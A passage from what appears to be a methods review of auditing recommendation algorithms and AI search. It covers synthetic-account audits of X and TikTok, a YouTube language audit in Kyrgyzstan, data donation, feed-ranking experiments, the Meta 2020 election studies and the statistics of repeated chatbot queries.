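The algebra is correct, but a bias can also change how strongly X responds to the signal. Suppose an older declared age adds 0.1 percentage points of toxic posts for every 10% of posts whose replies the account opens. The age effect is then 0.05 points for a person who opens replies on 5% of posts and 0.57 points, more than eleven times as large, for a synthetic account that opens them on 57%. Subtracting one condition from the other doesn't remove that exaggeration.

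In 243,259 decisions, the synthetic accounts opened the replies 57% of the time, liked 6% of posts and followed only 13 authors. Few people are likely to use X this way. But the accounts were about equally active in all four conditions, responding to between 62.5% and 63.7% of posts, so uneven behaviour is unlikely to explain differences between conditions. The experiment can show that X responds to a signal from accounts like these, but the size of the response, and perhaps its direction, may differ for people.

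Comparisons between personas lack even this protection. The contrast in toxic posts, +80% for left-leaning personas and −4% for right-leaning ones, depends on how GPT-4o plays each role. If it opens the replies to angry posts more readily when playing a left-leaning persona, X may then show that account more angry posts.

Other simulations give some reason for concern. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that politically aligned personas dramatically distorted political news, and warns that such agents can introduce quirks of their own. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) cites evidence that language models prefer like-minded contacts more strongly than people do. An auditor could test for these biases by running the same personas on a second language model, and again with actions set to match real users' habits.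 If the original run and both reruns gave the same result, it would be hard to attribute to GPT-4o.

### Repeating earlier audits of TikTok

Mosnar and colleagues tested whether published findings about TikTok still held, mainly by repeating a 2022 audit by Boeker and Urman and a 2024 audit by Vombatkere and colleagues. The work took about nine person-months over five months. One team's published code was incomplete, and the other's was no longer available. TikTok's web pages had also changed, and they kept changing during the study.

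The researchers ran 17 scenarios on TikTok's website in January and February 2025. In each, a control account and a "personalised" account ran at the same time, usually for four sessions of 250 videos about a day apart. The personalised account differed in one respect, such as its country, how long it watched certain videos, or whether it liked videos or followed their creators. The researchers repeated some scenarios with new accounts soon afterwards and found no significant differences.

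Several findings had changed since the earlier audits:

- Following a creator had been the strongest influence on the feed. In 2025, watching a video for longer was stronger.
- Watching more than 75% of a video had once added little. In 2025, letting a video play four times had a strong effect.
- Feeds of identical accounts had become less alike. Their average similarity was about 10%, compared with 35% in Boeker and Urman's audit.

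In the first result, following may have seemed to have little effect on the feed because TikTok's recommender never received the follows, although TikTok may instead have changed its ranking rule. The researchers requested their synthetic accounts' data from TikTok, as EU data protection law allows users to do. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only on the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared in the data as expected.

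The choice of metric also changed the results. One metric was the average view count, on the assumption that it falls as personalisation moves a feed towards niche videos. When an account watched random videos for longer, this average fell by only 2%, compared with 38% for the control, so watching seemed to reduce personalisation. Another metric counted two videos as similar if they had a matching hashtag. By that measure, the two feeds grew about 2 percentage points less alike. This shift is part of the evidence that watching was the strongest influence, but it is weak evidence because random liking made the feeds 9 points more alike.

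Feeds in different countries looked almost unrelated under a strict hashtag measure. Under the looser measure, most accounts outside the United States were still about 65% similar to US accounts, while US accounts were 80–90% similar to one another.

Small changes in the simulated user's behavior also mattered. Liking random videos had a different effect from liking videos on a consistent set of topics. With consistent topics, the share of matching videos fell at first but later overtook the share for accounts that watched such videos longer. A shorter audit would have ranked watching longer above liking. But if TikTok ignored the likes, even this pattern may be noise.

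### How these audits fail, and the signs

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The platform detects the accounts | Bans, repeated verification requests, missing sessions, or a trained account whose feed still looks untrained | Compare losses between the groups |
| The accounts behave unrealistically | Actions far more or less frequent than real users', or results that change with small edits to the script | Run a second kind of behaviour |
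| The platform ignores an action | The action is missing from the account's data export | Try each action on a test account before the audit |
| The finding goes out of date | A repeat with the same code and metric gives a different answer | Repeat the audit on a schedule and save every item shown |

Detection of synthetic accounts damages an audit most when it affects one group of accounts more than another. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the audit was impossible. A likely cause was that some proxy servers were not in the country the provider had advertised. To avoid suspicion, Morosini and colleagues created their accounts gradually, imitated human pauses and varied the session times. Even so, the typical account was active for only 12 of the 24 days, though the average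 number of active days hardly differed between the four conditions. Pecher and colleagues lost none of their 68 accounts.

Pecher and colleagues' results show how much a feed can depend on how the simulated user is trained. When they trained accounts on both cooking and a polarising topic, such as vaccines or US politics, cooking videos crowded out nearly everything else. When they trained accounts on US politics alone, political videos outnumbered cooking videos throughout, even though the accounts kept liking cooking videos.

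Accounts that liked videos from only one political side mostly received videos from that side. Accounts that liked videos from both sides equally received more left-leaning videos, although some earlier audits had found that TikTok favoured the right. An auditor who tested only one type of user could have reported that user's results as TikTok's general behaviour. The mixed accounts were tested four months after the others, so political events may explain part of the difference.

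An audit's findings can be out of date by the time they are published. The French YouTube audit appeared more than four years after the campaign it studied, and X has rewritten its ranking code since Morosini and colleagues collected their data. A repeat audit can show that results have changed, but the cause may be new videos rather than a new ranking rule. To tell which, a later auditor needs the first audit's code and list of recommended items, which many teams don't publish.

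### A YouTube audit in Kyrgyzstan

Most algorithm audits study the United States or Western Europe. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) began *Empire Amplifier* after families in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, told them they feared YouTube was leading children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. During earlier fieldwork, 70 of the 74 videos that researchers saw children watch were in Russian.

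The first experiment tested whether location affected recommendations. The team ran 232 new browser sessions in Bishkek and, at the same time, 232 in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. They used computers in Kyrgyzstan instead of proxy servers and discarded each synthetic user after one session. In Bishkek, YouTube's homepage recommended Kyrgyz and Russian videos about equally often. The results in Kochkor were not significantly different, so YouTube did not appear to adapt to the local language.

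In another experiment, synthetic users watched ten videos for children or adults, in Kyrgyz or Russian, and then browsed for eight steps. Those that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults continued to receive mostly Kyrgyz recommendations. Those that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos also received mostly Kyrgyz ones at first, but by the last step English and wordless videos were each more common than Kyrgyz. This supports the parents' fear that recommendations move away from Kyrgyz, but not that they always move to Russian. The evidence about Russian is stronger for search. Terms spelled the same in both languages, such as the Cyrillic for "Harry Potter", returned far more Russian videos than Kyrgyz ones.

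YouTube had plenty of Kyrgyz children's videos to recommend, since the researchers found more than 1,300 hours on just two channels. But the smaller supply might still explain some of the results. The researchers could not rule out that Russian videos rank higher because they are more numerous or more popular.

Labelling is especially hard in less-studied languages. The team found no public model that could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz, and titles were unreliable because YouTube translates some of them automatically. Students in Bishkek therefore labelled all 10,741 videos by hand, with two students for each video and a third to settle disagreements. At $0.09 per label, the first two labels for each video cost about $1,900 in total.

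The design did not transfer easily to another country. When the team repeated the audit in Algeria, they expected YouTube to favour French, but it most often recommended recitations of the Quran. They could not interpret the result because they did not know what local people were worried about.

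## Measuring what real users are shown

Synthetic accounts can show how a feed responds to a particular pattern of behaviour, but not how many people behave that way. To learn what people actually receive, an auditor needs the help of real users, in one of three ways:

| Method | What participants do | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data donation | Request their records from the platform and pass them on | Months or years of past activity, including on phones | Anything the platform leaves out of the file |
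| Recording panel | Install software that saves their feed as they scroll | Each post, its position and the time | Everything before installation, and often the mobile app |
| Feed experiment | Agree to a change in their feed | How the change affects what they see, do or believe | Effects on people who would not take part |

### Donating platform records

Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, used people's right to their own data under EU law to collect the histories of 347 TikTok users, with 9.2 million video views between July 2020 and February 2022. The procedure had five steps:

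1. The participant requests the file in TikTok's settings and waits a few days for it.
2. The participant opens the file in the researchers' donation tool. Before any data leave the participant's device, the tool deletes direct messages, profile details, IP addresses and purchases.
3. The participant chooses what else to share. Only the viewing history is compulsory. The tool warns that searches, comments and lists of followers can reveal a person's identity.
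4. The participant sends the remaining data and can answer a short survey. Payment ranged from $5 for the viewing history alone to $20 for everything.
5. The researchers look up each video's description, hashtags and length, because the viewing history contains only links and times.

In the last step, the researchers could not retrieve 17% of the 4.9 million different videos, because they had been deleted or their accounts had been made private. An audit of harmful content could miss some of the worst videos because moderators had already removed them.

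Paying donors also attracts cheats. Zannettou and colleagues compared every pair of viewing histories and found 31 copies or near-copies sent from different email addresses. To detect invented histories, they checked whether the links led to real videos. They found details for at least 70% of the videos in every donation, so it is unlikely that any history was entirely invented.

Only 10.3% of the views were of videos from accounts the participant already followed. The average participant followed about 40 accounts on the first day and 350 after 120 days, but the share stayed near 10%. This suggests that TikTok limits the share of such videos however many accounts a person follows. The evidence is indirect, because the viewing history doesn't record whether a video came from the main feed, a search or a friend's link.

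In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used the same donations to estimate how much of the feed was personalised. They counted a video as personalised if it was connected to the user's earlier activity, for instance by sharing a hashtag with a recently liked video. By this definition, TikTok personalised 30–50% of the first thousand videos. Popular hashtags can match by chance, so they also applied the method to a randomised baseline and to five automated accounts. Even a real match doesn't show that TikTok chose the video because it resembled the user's past interests.

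Other platforms' files have different gaps. According to *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025), YouTube's file omits the videos a user has liked, and the files from YouTube, Instagram and TikTok all omit the time a user spends on the platform each day. Zannettou and colleagues also found that TikTok's record of likes had a two-month gap for all 347 participants. An auditor should therefore examine a few test files before recruiting anyone.

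Auditors need to approach more people than surveys of willingness suggest. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study in which about 80% of people said they would donate their data, but only a third of those completed the process. At those rates, an auditor who wants 300 histories has to approach about 1,125 people.

### Recording feeds as people scroll

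A browser extension can save a feed as the platform sends it. In February 2023, researchers recorded the algorithmic and chronological Twitter feeds of 806 Americans at the same time. Comparing each person's two feeds removes differences between users. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report that the algorithm amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

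*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* used the same recordings to study which accounts gained visibility. Because 77% of the participants leaned left, the researchers matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Elon Musk's account appeared in 94 of these people's chronological feeds and 179 of their algorithmic feeds. Right-leaning accounts also gained visibility in the algorithmic feed, but this advantage disappeared after the researchers accounted for agitating posts, attention from Musk and verification status. This is evidence against a ranking rule that rewards right-wing politics as such, though a rule that rewards agitation could still favour the right in practice.

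Browser extensions can't record what mobile apps show, so auditors can ask a panel of participants to install a phone app that takes screenshots at intervals. The screenshots may include private messages from people who never agreed to take part. The app can reduce this risk by recording only while the audited platform is open, extracting the posts on the phone itself and then deleting the images. Before recruiting participants, the auditor should also decide who can read the data and when to delete it.

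In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used an extension that saved the first 100 posts of each feed to a file on the participant's computer. Participants then uploaded the file themselves. Although the researchers offered extra pay, only 784 of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey ran the extension at that stage.

### Correcting for who volunteers

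People who agree to share their feeds may see different content from those who refuse. Suppose harmful posts make up 6% of heavy users' feeds and 1% of light users' feeds. If half of a panel's members are heavy users, the panel's average is 3.5%. But if only a fifth of the population are heavy users, the true average is 2%.

As with strata of videos, the auditor can weight the two groups of users by their shares of the population, which gives 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. Each heavy user gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and each light user 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, so a panel of 1,000 people gives about the same precision as 735 people with equal weights.

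The correct weights also depend on which quantity the audit is estimating. The 2% is the harmful share of the average user's feed. If heavy users see four times as many posts as light users, they account for half of all views, and the harmful share of all views is 3.5%. The unweighted panel would estimate this second share correctly.

Auditors can weight only by characteristics they have measured and whose distribution in the population they know. *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024) used characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity. If heavy and light users in the example have the same mix of ages, genders and ethnicities, weighting by those characteristics leaves the estimate at 3.5%.

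Weighting by amount of use can fail too, because it assumes that light users who volunteer see the same content as light users who refuse. Suppose people who see more harmful posts are embarrassed to share their feeds, and harmful posts make up 3% of what light users who refuse see. If volunteers are a tiny part of the population, the true average is about 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 3% = 3.6%, but the weighted estimate is still 2%.

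Auditors can rarely measure the error that remains after weighting, but a US health project could because it had an outside benchmark. *RAILS* (2025) weighted data from All of Us, a volunteer-based research programme, and compared the results with a national health survey. For a question about where people usually go for care, weighting reduced the total discrepancy from 7.15% to 3.95%, so more than half of it remained.

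An auditor can at least report how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, the true average would reach 3% only if light users as a whole saw 2.25% harmful posts instead of 1%.

Some samples are too skewed for weighting to correct. Zannettou and colleagues aimed their Facebook advertisements at adults in the United States, but 52% of the participants were from Africa, perhaps because the payment was worth more there. Only 32% were from North or Central America, and 91% of all participants were 34 or younger, so an audit of older Americans would have had almost no participants to weight.

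### Changing the order of posts on X

To find out how a feed affects people, researchers have to change it for some of them, chosen at random. Random assignment keeps volunteer bias from distorting the comparison between groups, but the result may not apply to people who would never volunteer.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed the feeds of 1,256 X users without the company's help. Affective polarisation is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method:

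1. A browser extension intercepts the For You feed and sends it to the researchers' server, which adds about three seconds when the feed first opens.
2. A language model checks political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that express at least four count as polarising.
3. In one experiment, the server moves these posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserts additional ones from other participants' feeds. Each experiment has a control group whose posts keep their original order.
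4. Participants rate their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), both in the feed and in a survey after the experiment.

The researchers left every feed unchanged for three days and then intervened for seven, during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The follow-up survey gave these results:

| Experiment | Participants | Change in exposure | Change in warmth (95% interval) |
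|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer polarising posts | 727 | −91% | +2.1 points (0.2 to 4.1) |
| More polarising posts | 529 | +23% | −2.5 points (−4.8 to −0.2) |

Anger also fell or rose by about five points on a 100-point scale while people used the feed, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions afterwards. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so probably few gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

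The experiment tested the researchers' own ranking rules, so it shows that a rule that promotes polarising posts can make people more hostile, but not that X uses such a rule. Piccardi and colleagues suspect that ranking by engagement already amplifies these posts, because political posts drew more engagement than others. But they also found that polarising political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement could therefore increase the amount of politics in a feed without favouring the most hostile political posts.

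The results apply best to people who already see politics on X, because the researchers excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, about a quarter of those screened.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. It assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another added reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100. Daily use fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The effects might be larger if the platforms made the changes themselves, because the browser extension used in the study could not alter the mobile apps.

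Long studies lose many participants. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to the first survey and 3,739 to the last. They found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, which supports the comparison between feeds.

Researchers can avoid hidden ranking rules by building the feed themselves. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment around the 2024 US election in which researchers assigned 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds, to one of three feeds. *Detox for Social Media*, from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, reports that the feed that ranked posts by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. The researchers could only assume that their ranking rule resembled those of X and Meta.

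### Switching X's own algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested the algorithm X was using in summer 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 US users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

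| Outcome | Switching on, in percentage points | Switching off, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on were significant at the 5% level, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of political attitudes. This result comes from the 1,206 participants who had started on the chronological feed. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation.

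In the browser recordings, conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average, so the recordings can't show whether X favoured conservative posts directly or promoted popular posts that happened to be more conservative.

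Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm off had little effect because people kept following accounts they had found through it. People who had switched to the algorithmic feed followed more conservative activists, whose posts also appeared in their chronological feeds. If this explanation is right, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off can miss the influence the algorithm has already had.

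The two groups of users may also have reacted differently because they differed to begin with. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Weighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain the difference.

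### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

Meta worked with outside academics on a large set of studies during the 2020 US election. In one of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues randomly moved some consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The change reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram and increased the political and untrustworthy content they saw. It had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

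Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had changed the algorithmic feed during the experiment by Guess and colleagues. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures, some of which made untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures, which affected the control group because its members still used the algorithmic feed.

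The experiment found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Set the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed at 100, so that the algorithmic feed scores 59. The experiment ran for 91 days, from 24 September to 23 December, and the drop began on 3 November, so it affected the last 51 days. If the emergency measures caused the whole drop, they reduced the algorithmic feed's average to this fraction of its normal level:

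(40 × 1 + 51 × 0.76) / 91 ≈ 0.87

Without the measures, the algorithmic feed would have scored 59 / 0.87, or about 68, and the gap would have been 32% instead of 41%. The normal algorithm would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by less than the experiment suggested. The true correction could be larger or smaller because Bagchi and colleagues rated news websites, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with repeated reports. A surge in false claims after the election may also have hidden part of the measures' effect.

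Guess and colleagues had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. They responded to the criticism when *Science* published it, according to Courthouse News. The journal issued a correction to their paper in December 2024.

The random assignment is still valid despite the emergency measures. The experiment compared a chronological feed with the algorithmic feed that Meta ran in those weeks, which should not be treated as Facebook's normal feed. Guess and colleagues had registered their plan in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows researchers are studying it could change its algorithm to improve its image, though they do not show that Meta did this.

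The project's safeguards for independence did not prevent this problem. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence and took no money from the company. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a statement from CSMaP, a New York University research centre involved in the project, says that the academics proposed and selected the research questions. But Tech Policy Press's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* describes Meta as closely involved in shaping the questions, methods and workflow. Even researchers with complete freedom to choose questions and publish results need to know when the company changes the feed.

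Auditors who work without the company still face this risk, since X could also have changed its algorithm without telling Gauthier and colleagues. For most participants, they also had to rely on self-reports of whether the person had stayed on the assigned feed, which a company could have checked in its logs. An auditor who accepts a company's help should therefore require a dated list of ranking changes as part of the agreement, and separately record a sample of the control group's feeds. A sudden shift in the recorded feeds would reveal a change the company had left off the list.

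## Testing chatbots and AI search by repeated questioning

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one answer is only a sample of what it might say. The model picks its words partly at random, the search behind the answer may return different pages, and the company may be running an experiment on some users. Suppose a chatbot recommends fasting in 10% of its answers to a teenager's question about losing weight. An auditor who asks once will probably miss the recommendation, and would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95). An auditor who sees it on the first run can't tell from that run alone whether it appears in 10% of answers or in all of them.

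Chance is only one of the things that change an answer. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies and treats an answer as depending on the query, the user, the engine (the product that answers, such as ChatGPT or Perplexity), the time and chance. In practice, an auditor has to vary or fix seven things:

| Factor | What to do | Risk if ignored |
|---|---|---|
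| Run | Ask each question several times with nothing else changed | Chance looks like an effect |
| Wording | Test several phrasings that people might type | The finding holds for one phrasing only |
| Date | Send the versions under comparison within minutes of each other | News or an update looks like an effect |
| Place | Fix the country, or test each country the claim covers | Local results look universal |
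| Account history | Start a new conversation with memory off, or vary memory on purpose | Earlier chats leak into the answer |
| Access surface | Use the app or website if the claim is about ordinary users | The audit describes a product few people use |
| Engine | Test and report each product separately | One company's behaviour passes for everyone's |

### How much answers change from run to run

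In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity with the location set to Germany or the United States. They ran each combination of question, chatbot and location 50 times, which produced 60,000 answers. Every question called for a list, such as five robot vacuum cleaners for homes with pets. The 50 runs usually took less than 12 minutes, so news and model updates can hardly explain the differences among their answers.

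Two answers from the same engine to the same question, for the same country, named different first items 32% of the time. An auditor would see the same rate if one item came first in 80% of runs and another in the remaining 20%, because two runs would then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The rate varied widely between questions, and in about a quarter of the combinations of question, engine and country, the first item never changed.

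An item can also lose first place without leaving the list. When two answers had different first items, each list still included the other's first item in about 41% of cases. An audit that records only whether a newspaper or product appears would miss this change in rank, although readers probably pay most attention to the top of a list.

Switching engines changed the lists more than repeating the question on the same engine. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared lists using rank-biased overlap, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that gives the most weight to the top of each list. The score averaged 0.69 for two runs on the same engine and 0.51 for runs on different engines. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put the buffalo race Kambala first in all 200 runs, while Perplexity did not list it in any of its 100 runs. Repeating the question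 on one engine would not have revealed this disagreement. Switching country usually changed the lists much less, but it made a clear difference on at least one engine for about one question in six.

The choice of questions affects how stable an engine looks. Questions the researchers wrote themselves produced more consistent lists than questions from two existing collections, by about 0.13 to 0.15 on the same scale. An auditor who relies on invented questions may therefore underestimate how much answers vary for real users.

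### How many runs to make

The number of runs needed to show that a chatbot usually names a certain item first depends on how far that item leads the runner-up. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues simulated smaller audits by drawing samples from their own runs. Eight runs almost always identified the leader when it was at least 40 percentage points ahead, which was the case in seven out of ten combinations. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified the leader 51% of the time and 25 runs did so 60% of the time.

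A short calculation shows why close leads are so expensive. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of runs in which the top two items come first. With n runs, the 95% margin of error for the lead is:

margin = 1.96 × √([p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²] / n)

Setting the margin equal to the lead and solving for n gives:

n = 1.96² × [p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the two items come first in 60% and 20% of runs, then:

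n = 3.84 × (0.80 − 0.16) / 0.16 ≈ 16

If the shares are 35% and 25%, then:

n = 3.84 × (0.60 − 0.01) / 0.01 ≈ 227

Even with this many runs, the auditor has only about a 50% chance of a significant result, because the measured lead will fall below the true one about half the time. An 80% chance requires about 32 and 463 runs, respectively. When two items are this close, it is more sensible to report how often each came first than to name a winner.

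Some researchers recommend asking each question a fixed seven or eight times. The figure comes from *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026), which studied how often AI search mentions particular brands and websites. Martinez calls it a starting point, since it rests on a small set of Swiss questions and at most ten repeats, and suggests repeating each question until the margin of error is narrow enough. The auditor should choose that margin in advance, because stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant would produce too many false positives.

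A claim about the average over many questions calls for a different plan. Suppose a chatbot gets 15% of voting questions wrong on average, but its error rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. An auditor who can afford 1,000 answers could divide them in several ways:

| Questions | Runs per question | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.1 |
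| 500 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.6 |

Asking more questions once each gives the most precise average, but the auditor then can't separate chance from real differences between questions. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) recommends running each query at least twice on every occasion, which in this example reduces precision only slightly.

Small changes in an average may still be noise. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) found that 95% intervals for a website's share of citations were commonly 5–7 percentage points wide on OpenAI's SearchGPT. If a newspaper's measured share fell from 12% to 9%, the auditor would need repeated samples before concluding that the engine had begun to disfavour it.

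### Small edits and the passage of time

Small edits that don't change a question's meaning can change the sources returned. Grossman made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark. For Google's AI Overviews, the rank-biased overlap between two source lists fell from 0.69 for identical queries to 0.49 for edited ones. For ordinary Google results, it fell from 0.86 to 0.74. Gemini's lists already varied so much for identical queries that the edits made almost no difference (0.52 against 0.50). Switching from a phone to a desktop also changed AI Overviews' sources much more than switching from Newark to Austin did.

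Over a single day, chance seems to cause far more of the variation in cited sources than drift does. Schulte and colleagues put 32 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode between January and March 2026. The average Jaccard similarity of the sources from one day to the next was between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the topic. In a separate test of runs within 24 hours of each other, it was between 0.32 and 0.43. At 0.35, two lists of ten sources have about five in common. The second test included only answers that cited sources, which excluded more than half of ChatGPT's.

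Drift matters much more over weeks. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, repeated queries after two months and found that only 18% of the web pages behind AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary search results. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examined which pages of a website the engines cited most. Within a two-week period, 63–67% of the variation between pages was repeatable. Ten weeks later, the share of variation still in common was 29% for Gemini, 14% for ChatGPT and zero for Perplexity. Auditors can therefore infer little from one fortnight's citations about what the engines will cite a few months later.

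The substance of an answer can change much faster. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that an engine could answer with yes, no or neither. On the least stable system, the answer changed in 27% of cases within five minutes, and the highest rate after 24 hours was 28%. Answers changed even though the researchers had set the models' temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero. An auditor who does the same still has to repeat the questions.

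### Where AI Overviews get their information

Google says AI Overviews present information "backed up by top web results". Kirsten and colleagues found that, on average, 53% of the domains an AI Overview drew on were absent from the top ten ordinary results for the same query, and 27% from the top 100. Xu and colleagues found a smaller gap for trending queries, with about 30% of the cited domains not appearing on the first page.

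It is unclear whether these sources are more or less credible than ordinary results. Xu and colleagues scored domains from 0 to 1 for credibility, and AI Overviews' sources averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for first-page results. Grossman examined questions about US politicians and found slightly more sources of questionable credibility in AI Overviews (11.4%) than in ordinary results (10.6%). The two studies used different queries and ratings, and both lacked ratings for a large share of the sources, including many social media pages.

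A credible source doesn't guarantee an accurate summary. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compared each with the pages cited:

| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported, explicitly or in broader terms | 89.0% |
| Not addressed by the cited pages | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagreed with each other | 1.4% |

Some of the 7% may have had support in text that the researchers could not retrieve, such as paywalled articles and social media posts. The comparison also checks answers only against their sources, so an answer can match a source and still be false. In December 2025, Grossman searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua a few hours before it began. The AI Overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but only one, a satirical sports account on Facebook,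 made that claim.

### Tracing the variation in Reddit's AI search

Reddit Answers responds to questions by summarising Reddit posts and comments. For *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) took 10,000 real requests for advice from 20 Reddit communities and had a language model shorten each one into a query. The original posts would have been unrealistic queries, and Reddit Answers refused about three quarters of them, mostly because they were too long. The researchers submitted every query three times, with about five hours between runs.

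Two runs of the same question on Reddit Answers used exactly the same posts in 41.8% of cases when the question came from a large community, but only 24.6% when it came from a small one. When the posts were the same, the text of the two answers was nearly identical in 90% of cases for large communities and 75% for small ones. The text was almost never nearly identical when the posts differed. Most of the variation therefore arose in the search for posts, before the model began writing. An auditor who wanted to make Reddit Answers more consistent would have to recommend changes to that search.

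ChatGPT seems to work differently. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that even when two ChatGPT runs used the same search query and cited the same websites, their lists had an average rank-biased overlap of 0.82, where 1 means identical lists. The model may have written different answers from the same material, or it may have read different pages that it did not cite. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the citations alone.

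The Reddit audit also used the original posts to test what the search favours. Each query came from a post that was clearly relevant to it, yet Reddit Answers retrieved that post for only 36% of queries from large communities and 43% from small ones. Posts with more upvotes were more likely to appear, and within a discussion the system favoured comments that were already prominent. Its summaries used "I" and "my" much less than the comments they drew on, so a person looking for others' experiences of a diagnosis may receive something closer to general advice. These findings are associations, so they don't show that Reddit's ranking rule uses upvotes directly.

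### Testing through the API or the chat interface

Most researchers send their questions through an API because it is fast and cheap. But ordinary users see the app or website, where the company adds instructions, filters and tools. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how much this matters for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, covered abilities such as mathematics, as well as social bias and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

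The researchers tried to make the access surface the only difference:

- They created new accounts with the same settings and subscription for each company, and sent every request from the same network.
- They switched off memory and chat history, and opened a fresh browser for each trial and a new chat for each question.
- They switched off web search and other tools. Gemini had no such switch, so they told it not to search.
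- They submitted each question to the API and the chat interface within seconds, to keep updates from affecting only one of them.
- They removed formatting from the answers and graded both sets in the same way.

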